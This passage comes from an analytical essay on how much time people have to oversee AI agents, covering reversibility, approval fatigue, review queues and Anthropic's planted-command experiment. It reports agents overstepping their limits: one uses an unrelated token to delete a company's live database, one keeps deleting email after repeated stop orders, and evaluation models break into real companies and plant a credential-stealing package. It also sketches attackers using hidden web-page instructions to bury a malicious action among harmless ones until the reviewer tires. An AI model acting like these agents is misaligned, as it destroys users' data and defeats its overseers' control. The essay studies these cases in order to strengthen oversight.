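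Closer scrutiny of plans is a plausible explanation, and it is the one Anthropic gives. But the figures don't show how long users spent on either, and plans and prompts ask for different decisions. A prompt typically covers one command, while a plan covers many. Suppose users object to 3% of individual steps, independently of one another, and reject a plan if they object to any step in it. They would reject a plan of 16 steps this often:

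1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

That matches Anthropic's figure even if users take no extra care over each step. Real plans vary in length and users don't judge the steps independently, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much of the gap could come from the amount of work being reviewed.

A rejection may also express a preference. A user might reject a sound plan because they would rather use a different database, or because reading it made them realise they wanted something else. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. Rejecting a permission prompt is less likely to express a preference, since most prompts are for routine commands. Anthropic says most are probably safe, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them.

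To compare plans and prompts fairly, researchers would need to plant equally serious errors in both, then record how many errors users caught and how long they took. Anthropic has planted dangerous commands in permission prompts, but it hasn't reported an equivalent test for plans. Without such a test, the 39% is good evidence that users engage with plans, but it only weakly suggests that they catch more errors in them.

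### When reviewers use the extra time

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a human reviewer had stopped a code change that an agent made without authorisation. This one case doesn't show how often reviewers stop such changes, or whether more time would help those who don't. Drivers given more time often used some of it before they touched the controls, but a reviewer can approve a document in two seconds, however long the review window is. In the student experiment, only 15 of the 47 participants said they had frequently used all their time.

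People seem to make better use of the time when they have a reason to doubt the answer. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 479 people, some of whom got more time when the AI was unsure of its prediction. The participants also had three facts about each student that the AI lacked. When the AI was unsure and wrong, the share of correct answers was:

| Conditions | Correct |
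|---|---|
| With AI, 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| With AI, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| With AI, 25 seconds and a note that its confidence was low | 43.8% |
| Without AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |

The extra 7.5 seconds alone made almost no difference. Adding the note raised the share by about six points, but nobody received the note without the extra time, so the two may have worked together. People without the AI still did much better in the same 25 seconds. They evidently had enough time and information to find the answer, and the AI's prediction led many of the people who had the AI away from it.

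A reviewer also has to think that checking is worth the effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through the costs in an experiment where AI reviewers checked AI drafts. Looking up everything in a draft cost the equivalent of 27 minutes, and missing an error cost 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check pays for itself when:

error rate × 600 minutes > 27 minutes

Checking saves time on average only when the error rate is above 4.5%. At 1%, skipping the check saves 27 minutes and loses an average of six to missed errors, so a reviewer who leaves the time unused may be making a reasonable choice. If each missed error lost 100 hours instead, the threshold would fall to 0.45%. The AI reviewers nearly always checked everything or nothing, switching close to the threshold. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but the same reasoning would lead them to check less as an agent became more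 reliable. They would have a good reason to keep checking only if they knew that some of its rare errors were very damaging.

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error they don't recognise. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those that were wrong by four. More time may help reviewers catch small errors, but a clearer standard for what counts as a good rating might help more.

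Better tools can reduce the time needed for review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing court cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. People who used it were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster than those who didn't. The redesigned agent log, by contrast, saved time without catching more errors, so such tools need to be tested on the errors they are meant to reveal.

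Habits from hurried work may persist after the pressure ends. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Those who started without a timer were significantly faster in their next untimed block, after a timed one. Practice probably explains some of this, since they had also solved more puzzles by then. But the researchers suspect that people learned a quick way of working and kept it, even where it made them less accurate. If so, reviewers who have spent weeks clearing a queue may not go back to reading carefully as soon as they have more time.

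## How soon an agent's action can no longer be undone

People can reverse most of what agents do, often for days afterwards, but a few actions are final as soon as the agent takes them. An agent's speed is a poor guide to whether its action can be reversed. If it moves a thousand emails to the trash in seconds, their owner may still have a month to restore them. But a message that took the agent an hour to write may be impossible to recall once it is sent.

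### Three clocks

Accounts of agents going wrong often run together three different times:

- how long the action takes
- how long it takes someone to notice
- how long the effect stays reversible

How long an overseer has to review an agent's action depends only on how long its effect stays reversible, and some of that time passes before the overseer notices the effect. The duration of the action matters mainly when nobody can reverse the effect afterwards, because the overseer must then stop the agent partway.

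TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate of about 466 files a second, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have kept about 90% of them. A user with a backup from that morning could have restored nearly everything even after the deletion finished.

One action can also do several kinds of harm, each with its own deadline for undoing it. Suppose an agent changes a price on a shop's website from $90 to $9. The owner can correct the price at any time, but has to review orders placed at the wrong price before the goods ship, because it's hard to get goods back once customers have received them.

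### What share of actions is irreversible

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, which put the median Claude Code turn at about 45 seconds, also estimated from different data how many actions are irreversible. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Turn length doesn't measure reversibility, since a user may be able to discard every edit from a 45-minute turn but be unable to take back an email sent to a client in a 45-second one.

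Anthropic studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude read each call and its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged how risky the action was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse it. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

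The 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but sometimes saw involvement where there was none. Being involved "in some way" also requires much less than reviewing the action. The share was 67% for calls on the most complex tasks and 87% for calls on the simplest.

The 0.8% could be wrong in either direction. Claude had access to the call but not to what the customer's system did with it. An email tool might hold each message for approval, so an action that looks final could still be reversed. A deletion might look routine but be permanent because there is no backup. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real effect, and Anthropic couldn't tell these apart from the rest.

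The sample also overrepresents long tasks, because an agent that edits a file 200 times contributes 200 calls. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, where small, reversible edits are common. The share of irreversible calls is probably much higher for an agent that answers customers or issues refunds.

Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. In a task of 100 calls, if each call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be:

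1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster, so that many tasks contain none and some contain dozens. Most are also correct and don't need to be undone. At an invented rate of one mistake per 1,000 irreversible actions, a million calls would include eight irreversible mistakes. The study doesn't estimate the real rate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, but the rate can't be calculated from a count of failures alone.

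The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have gained new abilities since. In August 2026 Claude gained an optional setting that lets it send, answer and forward Gmail messages without the user's approval. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) lists the feature as a potential hazard, with no incidents at the time. If many people use it, the share of agent actions that can't be undone will probably rise.

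### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, and the database was hosted by a company called Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts the first 30 hours. The last row of the timeline comes from Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

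| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, before the deletion | The agent meets a login problem in a test copy of the system, looks for an access token and finds one in an unrelated file |
| The next 9 seconds | The agent deletes the storage volume that holds the live database and its backups |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday morning | Rental firms face arriving customers without a record of their bookings |
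| After more than 30 hours | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
| Monday | Railway's chief executive tells Crane that it has recovered the data |

Nine seconds is more than three times the average driver's takeover time. But the deletion was a single request to Railway's servers, so pressing "stop" after three seconds probably wouldn't have prevented it. Someone watching closely would have had a better chance a little earlier, when the agent started searching for an access token (a long password that lets a program act on an account). Crane doesn't say how long the search took. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, and he says he didn't know it could also delete data.

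Crane noticed the deletion quickly, so the delay in noticing did little harm, but he had no way to reverse it himself. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions made through Railway's API, the interface for other software, had no such period. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to API deletions.

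Whether the deletion could be undone depended on who was trying to undo it. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee said on the company's support forum that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Yet Railway recovered PocketOS's data after a deletion of the same kind, apparently in full, though for three days the people best placed to know whether the loss was permanent either didn't know or couldn't say. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, but not whether the recovered data came from them.

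The data came back on Monday, too late to help the rental firms on Saturday. PocketOS had put them back online with a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Only an overnight recovery would have prevented that disruption.

Other owners have recovered less. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups restored only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show couldn't air.

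### An inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she said so. The agent was built on OpenClaw, software she ran on a computer at home, and it had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that her real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room for its working record and condensed it, leaving out her instruction to wait.

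The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it again in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

Yue was watching, understood the problem within about a minute and acted at once, but the agent carried on after her messages. The delay came in the last step of supervision, the wait for an intervention to take effect. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

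The loss may not have been permanent. At least one command in the screenshot was to "trash" messages, and Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. Administrators of an organisation's accounts can restore them for another 25 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. If everything went to the trash, Yue had at least 30 days to review the deletions, about 14,000 times as long as the three minutes she spent typing at the agent. Neither Goldman nor Windows Central reports whether she got the messages back. The incident is better evidence that a stop command can fail than that the review window was short, though people tell it as an example of an agent outrunning its user.

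### Faults that stayed for weeks or months

A long window can also pass without anyone catching the mistake. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days later.

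Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Nothing suggests that the reviewers were short of time. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish users' complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The company doesn't say whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code.

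Anthropic could have withdrawn the code on any of those 15 days. It reset users' usage limits, but it couldn't give back the effort they had spent working with a forgetful assistant.

Some agents' actions have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to break into fictional companies. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and the models broke into real companies instead. The earliest cases date to April. Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

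A later search found a fourth incident, which had happened in January, more than six months earlier. According to Anthropic, each run in these incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone following the log would have had hours to step in, far longer than Crane or Yue had. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

### Which actions stay reversible longest

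Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the type of action, as with Railway's two ways of deleting the same volume. Some types still tend to leave people more time than others, so the table lists them roughly from most time to least.

| Action | Typical window | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft or local edit | Days or longer | Someone relies on it, or the only earlier copy is lost |
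| Code merged but not yet live | Until release | Users or other programs start to run it |
| Code already live | Indefinite for the code, often none for its effects | The code sends, charges or deletes something |
| Deletion | None to several weeks | The trash empties, or there was no backup |
| Payment or refund | Hours, or none | The recipient withdraws the money |
| Sent message | None once someone has read it | The recipient reads it or acts on it |
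| Published password or other secret | None once someone has copied it | Anyone, including a program, makes a copy |

Google's guide for administrators lists deleted email drafts among the items administrators can't restore, so an agent that deletes an unfinished email may do more lasting damage than one that deletes a received email.

Restoring the old version of live code is often quick, but it doesn't undo what the new version did while it was running. A program that shows customers the wrong colour leaves little to repair, but one that overwrites their addresses may leave a lot, even if it ran for only a minute.

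The newsletter Bashmatica gives the example of an agent that issues a refund by mistake. The company can recover the money only until the customer withdraws it, which may be hours later or immediately. The newsletter also argues that agents tend to rank their options backwards. Passing a case to a person is fully reversible, since nothing has happened yet, but an agent may treat it as the most serious option because it interrupts someone. The agent may then choose the refund, which looks minor but could be impossible to undo.

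A message can be undone only for a short time, but its harm is hard to rank. If a client receives an invoice for $1,400 instead of $140, a correction an hour later usually settles the matter, even though the original can no longer be unsent. A correction doesn't remedy a leaked customer list. The owner of a leaked password can replace it, which stops anyone from using it later but doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it.

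### When a pipeline removes the pause

Software teams often use an automated pipeline, a chain of programs that tests a code change, merges it into the main version and deploys it (puts it into use). In a cautious setup, the pipeline stops after the tests so that a person can read the change before it is merged. The change does not affect users while it waits, so the reviewer can spend an afternoon on it. If the team lets the pipeline merge and deploy whatever passes the tests, a change can reach users before anyone has reviewed it.

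Suppose an agent finishes a change to a billing program at 2:00. The tests end at 2:10 and the new version goes live at 2:15. A reviewer who opens the change at 4:00 sees that it doubles every total. The code is still just as easy to revert, but it has been running for an hour and three quarters. At 20 invoices an hour, 35 clients have already received the wrong bill. Under the cautious setup, the same review at 4:00 would have prevented all 35 errors.

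In this example the pipeline put the first irreversible effect before the review instead of after it. The change took just as long to read, and the mistake was just as easy to see. Teams accept this order because most changes are harmless, and waiting for a reviewer who would have approved the change anyway only holds up work. A pause also doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch a mistake, since the faulty change to Claude Code got past both human and automated reviewers.

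Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API ran every authorised request immediately because deployment scripts relied on that. Someone who writes a script decides beforehand what it may delete, and can reread it or try it on a test system before it touches real data. An agent may choose to delete something only moments before it sends the request. When PocketOS's agent used this interface designed for scripts, no person had considered the deletion beforehand.

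Other people's automated systems can also act on what an agent does before anyone can undo it. In one of the security tests that reached the internet, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware, without anyone having to choose the package or click anything. The hidden code sent out the company's credentials, which Claude used to get further into its systems. PyPI's automated security systems then removed the package before Anthropic knew about it.

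## How volume shortens the time per decision

Although permission prompts and drafts can wait, someone who runs several agents may have only seconds for each one, because the agents produce them faster than anyone can read them. Many people then approve without looking closely. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. The testers did worse after dozens of prompts, but most of those who saw the command early in a session also approved it.

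### Six agents and one user

Suppose one person runs six agents, and each turn takes 45 seconds, the median that Anthropic's February study found for Claude Code. If every agent starts its next turn as soon as it finishes the last, the person's average time for each turn is:

45 seconds ÷ 6 = 7.5 seconds

A person overseeing six agents has 480 turns to judge every hour, or 7.5 seconds for each. That is close to the seven seconds that many researchers give a distracted driver to take over. But the driver usually has one hazard to deal with and then a clear road for a while, whereas the person overseeing agents goes straight on to the next turn. The agents may also be doing six different jobs, so the person has to spend some of the 7.5 seconds remembering what each one was supposed to do.

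The person can spend a minute on one turn, because no single turn has a deadline of 7.5 seconds. But eight more turns will end during that minute, and the person can catch up only by skipping some or reading them faster.

The calculation exaggerates the pace, partly because it treats a median as an average. A few turns last more than 40 minutes, so the average must be longer than the median. If the average were three minutes, a turn would end every 30 seconds. Real agents also spend much of their time waiting, often for the person reviewing their work.

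### How much Anthropic's staff would have to read

Anthropic has measured how much work agents do for its own employees, who use them heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports a ratio of 19 to one in the company's research groups. Even non-technical staff would have needed about half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

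The study also estimates reading time by department, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) lists the results in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. The last two columns of the table convert them into 300-word pages and show how long a person who has ten hours a week for reading could spend on each page.

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Pages | Time per page in 10 hours |
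|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 600 | 60 s |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 1,300 | 28 s |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 2,150 | 17 s |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 21,200 | 1.7 s |

At the study's reading speed, a page takes 72 seconds, so nobody in the table could read everything in ten hours. The engineers couldn't finish even if they read for all 168 hours of the week. Checking takes much longer than reading. A suitable rate for a careful inspection for defects is one page an hour, and at that rate the marketing employee would need 600 hours a week.

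These figures overstate the burden, because a person doesn't need to read everything an agent writes. Much of it is probably intermediate work that nobody will use. If only one page in 20 matters, an engineer with ten hours has 34 seconds for each of those pages instead of 1.7. But someone has to find those pages, and agents don't yet help much with that. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared agents to children who ask for help with equal urgency whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger.

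Hochstein connects this to an older complaint about automation. A good colleague keeps track of what you're busy with and decides whether to interrupt. These agents can't do that well because they have a poor model of the user's goals. If all requests look equally urgent, the user has to open each one to see which needs more than a few seconds.

Employees have responded by building agents that sort other agents' requests or review their work. Dominguez reports that specifying and monitoring agents in this way took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% by the following spring. These added agents may reduce the number of items that reach a person, but they also give that person another system to look after. If the sorting agent classes an injury report as a routine supply request, nobody may look at it for days.

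### Agents that wait

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person. So six agents would not run nonstop, at least there.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) says that the six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours leaves out waits longer than 30 minutes, which suggests that it includes shorter ones. The ratio also assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. It could therefore mean that each employee has six sessions open, most of them idle. If 80% of the six agent hours were waiting, an average of only 1.2 agents would be working at any moment. This estimate is rough because the 80% figure and the ratio may not cover the same hours.

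This waiting supports the view that reviewers are not rushed, because an agent stopped at a prompt does no harm until the user answers.

But the waiting also has a cost, which rises with the care the user takes. Suppose the user goes round six agents in order, spends the same time on each turn, and sends each agent back to work for another 45 seconds. Once the user spends nine seconds or more on each turn, the agents start to queue:

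share of time an agent waits = 1 − 45 ÷ (6 × seconds spent on each turn)

| Time spent on each turn | Turns reviewed per hour | Share of time each agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 s | 400 | 17% |
| 30 s | 120 | 75% |
| 1 min | 60 | 88% |
| 5 min | 12 | 98% |

In this example, a user who checks each turn for five minutes gets 12 turns an hour from six agents, while one who glances at each for nine seconds gets 400. The careful user's output is 97% lower, so anyone with a target to meet has a reason to check faster, even without a deadline.

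Anthropic's 80% would correspond to about 38 seconds per turn. Its employees don't necessarily spend that long looking at each turn, since some of the waiting must have happened while they were in meetings, and the estimate would change if turns were longer. The 80% does show that agents can be idle most of the time while their user is in a hurry. An employee in the study described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible", and the army of Claudes in Quiroz-Gutierrez's title comes from another employee's description of the job.

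Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent waiting overnight for an answer may do little harm if nobody needs its work until later in the week. The pressure to keep it running could come from habit or from a manager who counts finished tasks. A company that cared more about errors could tell its staff to let the agents wait, although that instruction is hard to follow when colleagues are finishing more work.

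Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for his phone app. Another Claude session approved the plans and merged the finished work, so the agents never had to wait for a person. Even so, the model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest went to things such as running tests, building the app, and waiting for the managing session's next message.

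Each feature took an average of 80 minutes, and the model was idle for about 59 of those. This suggests that a person could do some of the review while the tests ran, without delaying the feature. However, the data come from one developer on one night, and the AI agent that sorted the time into categories for Blahunka estimated that about 10% of it is miscategorized.

### Code waiting for review

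Programmers usually propose a change in a pull request, which colleagues can read before anyone merges it into the main program. If AI agents write more changes and colleagues have no more time for review than before, either the changes pile up or colleagues spend less time on each one.

Output has risen. Dominguez reports that Anthropic's engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved code changes) as in December 2025. He trusts this figure less than any other in the study, and it may partly reflect engineers dividing their work into smaller pieces. The increase looks smaller among business customers who adopted auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks Claude Code's commands in the user's place. Anthropic reports that these users ship about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been keener to begin with.

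Even a 25% increase in pull requests causes trouble when reviewers have no time to spare. If a team that can properly review 40 a week starts to receive 50 and keeps its old pace, its backlog grows by ten a week. After 13 weeks, 130 are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than three weeks for its turn. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend 20% less time on each. Keeping up with a fivefold increase would cut a 30-minute review to six minutes.

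It is hard to tell from output figures whether queues are growing or reviews are getting shorter in practice. The figures count changes that engineers made or shipped, but not how many are waiting or how long anyone spent reading them. Shorter reviews would be harder to notice than a growing queue because they would look like higher productivity.

Agents that work overnight also put pressure on reviewers' time, because their changes arrive together. Anthropic describes a customer, Nuro, whose research agents return finished pull requests for review by morning. A reviewer with one free hour would have about five and a half minutes for each of eleven features like Blahunka's. Blahunka avoided such a queue only because he let an AI system merge the work.

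There is some evidence that the extra code at Anthropic isn't worse. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who kept their old tools. Engineers produced more after adopting agents, and they later deleted or reverted the agents' code just as often as their own handwritten code from the same month and part of the program. This is weaker evidence about review, because people revert a change only after someone notices a fault. If hurried reviewers missed more faults in both kinds of code, the two rates could still be equal.

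### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer, to find out how well people check what they approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

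Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that a tester blocked. The other two numbers in the table follow from those totals.

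| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, the testers caught about 5%. Having them check whatever auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. So the testers did no better on the commands auto mode missed than on the others, and may have done worse. The results don't include how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands, so a reviewer whouselessly refused everything would score 100% on this test.

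The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many mostly harmless prompts is usually called approval fatigue.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, though. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved the other 874. Shorter sessions would therefore have helped only a little. The experiment doesn't show why testers missed so many commands from the start. They may not have read the prompts, or may not have recognised the danger when they did.

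They may also have had no reason to care. The code wasn't theirs, and they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed it. Someone paid to get through a session in a test environment might sensibly approve whatever appears. A developer with a live database and a boss would probably look harder. That developer would also know the project, so they would more quickly see that a command was deleting the wrong folder.

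Other features of the design should have made the testers do better than people at work. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful, and the planted command was obviously dangerous. Real mistakes can be much harder to spot. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database using a token that its owner didn't know could delete anything, so a prompt that named the token might not have alarmed him.

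Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, but it doesn't plausibly explain a gap of 75 percentage points unless the commands happened to suit auto mode very well. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap either, because with this many testers the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points.

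The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, or how many testers reached 50 prompts. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts in a session, they would make up more of the late group, and part of the decline would come from that change in the mix of testers. The testers might also have reasonably concluded from 50 harmless prompts in a row that prompts in this environment were harmless, which would look the same as fatigue in the results.

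A better test would place the command at random, pay testers for catching it, and record how many seconds they spent on each prompt. If the paid testers caught most of the commands, the main problem would be motivation. If they read slowly and still missed them, it would be a lack of knowledge.

Developers sometimes approve harmful actions even in their own projects, where they have something to lose. Anthropic studied users' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, this isn't the rate in ordinary use.

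### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. People often cite high approval rates like this as a sign that nobody is reading the prompts, and Anthropic says the figure suggests many users click by reflex.

A 97% approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully a user reviews prompts. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, 30 of them dangerous. The first reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous ones. The second rejects 30 at random without reading any, which stops about one dangerous command and lets about 29 through. Both approve 97%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a user who approved 97% would be too cautious.

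Telling the two users apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous. This is why the planted command in the tester experiment is much more informative, and why Reid and colleagues want organisations to plant known errors among the items their reviewers see.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are narrow, but others let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. About 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

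Switching off some prompts leaves a programmer more time for each remaining decision, but whether this makes them safer depends on which prompts they switch off. A programmer who lets an agent run the same harmless test without asking may remove 40 prompts a day and have more attention left for the other ten. Someone who lets the agent run every Python program also removes the prompts for dangerous ones.

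### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models that trade-off. A guard, software that scores the risk of each action an agent takes, lets the low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. If it sends too few, dangerous actions run unseen, but if it sends too many, the person gets tired and approves dangerous actions along with safe ones.

In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity C. After that, each further review lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. For the nth review beyond the start of the session, when n is greater than C:

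chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews and 80% of them at the 35th. The rate falls to 20% by the 65th review and stays there.

Turan ran this on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. He had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block, and chose many because they were hard to judge. He then varied how many actions the guard sent to the person.

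| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that pass when a person sees everything | At the best setting | Share of actions sent to the person at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

At a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions pass if the reviewer has to look at all 125 actions. At the best setting, the reviewer looks at 80 and about 35 dangerous actions pass. Showing the reviewer fewer actions therefore stops about 12 more dangerous ones, even though the guard now lets some through without review.

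Raising the capacity from 25 to 50 without changing the guard helps about as much, cutting the share that passes from 57% to 39%. Raising the capacity and changing the guard together cuts it to 22%. If capacity works as the model assumes, a second reviewer who takes half of the actions would help about as much as a well-chosen threshold.

Turan says these results follow from the fatigue curve he assumed. He didn't measure the capacity, the two-point decline or the 20% floor in real people. If reviewers never tired and caught everything, showing them every action would be best. If they recovered after a break, the best setting would depend on when they took breaks. He calls for a study of real reviewers.

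The tester experiment came out two months later and is the closest to such a study so far. Detection was lower after many prompts, which supports the direction of the curve, but two points can't establish its shape. The experiment also suggests that Turan's starting point is far too high, since his fresh reviewer catches everything and Anthropic's fresh testers caught 17%. With reviewers like them, keeping people fresh could raise detection by at most about 12 percentage points, from 5% to 17%, so most dangerous actions would get through at any setting.

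People can also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. The reviewers were simulated, so real people might agree more or less. But a reviewer with seconds for each decision has to settle questions on which careful people may differ, and some approvals counted as misses in Turan's model could be reasonable.

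Attackers can also exploit fatigue. Someone who can influence what an agent does, perhaps through instructions hidden in a web page, could surround one malicious action with dozens of harmless ones and wait for the user to stop reading. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who could handle 25 reviews before tiring. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions produced 44 reviews, 19 over capacity, so the malicious action had roughly a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to tire. With 250 harmless actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious action about 80% of the time under either guard.

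## Whether systems can be made to wait for people

Some fast systems are already designed to give people time to respond. A car with conditional automation normally gives its driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins stopping by itself. British nuclear plants should be able to handle a fault for about half an hour before anyone has to act, and US stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too far too quickly. Similar delays work for AI agents, often with less harm, because an unsent email, for example, can safely sit for days. But a delay helps only if someone uses the time and the agent can't bypass the delay.

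### Ten seconds in a car

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that drive a car along a motorway at up to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver back, the car has to:

1. issue a takeover request and keep driving
2. make the request more insistent within four seconds
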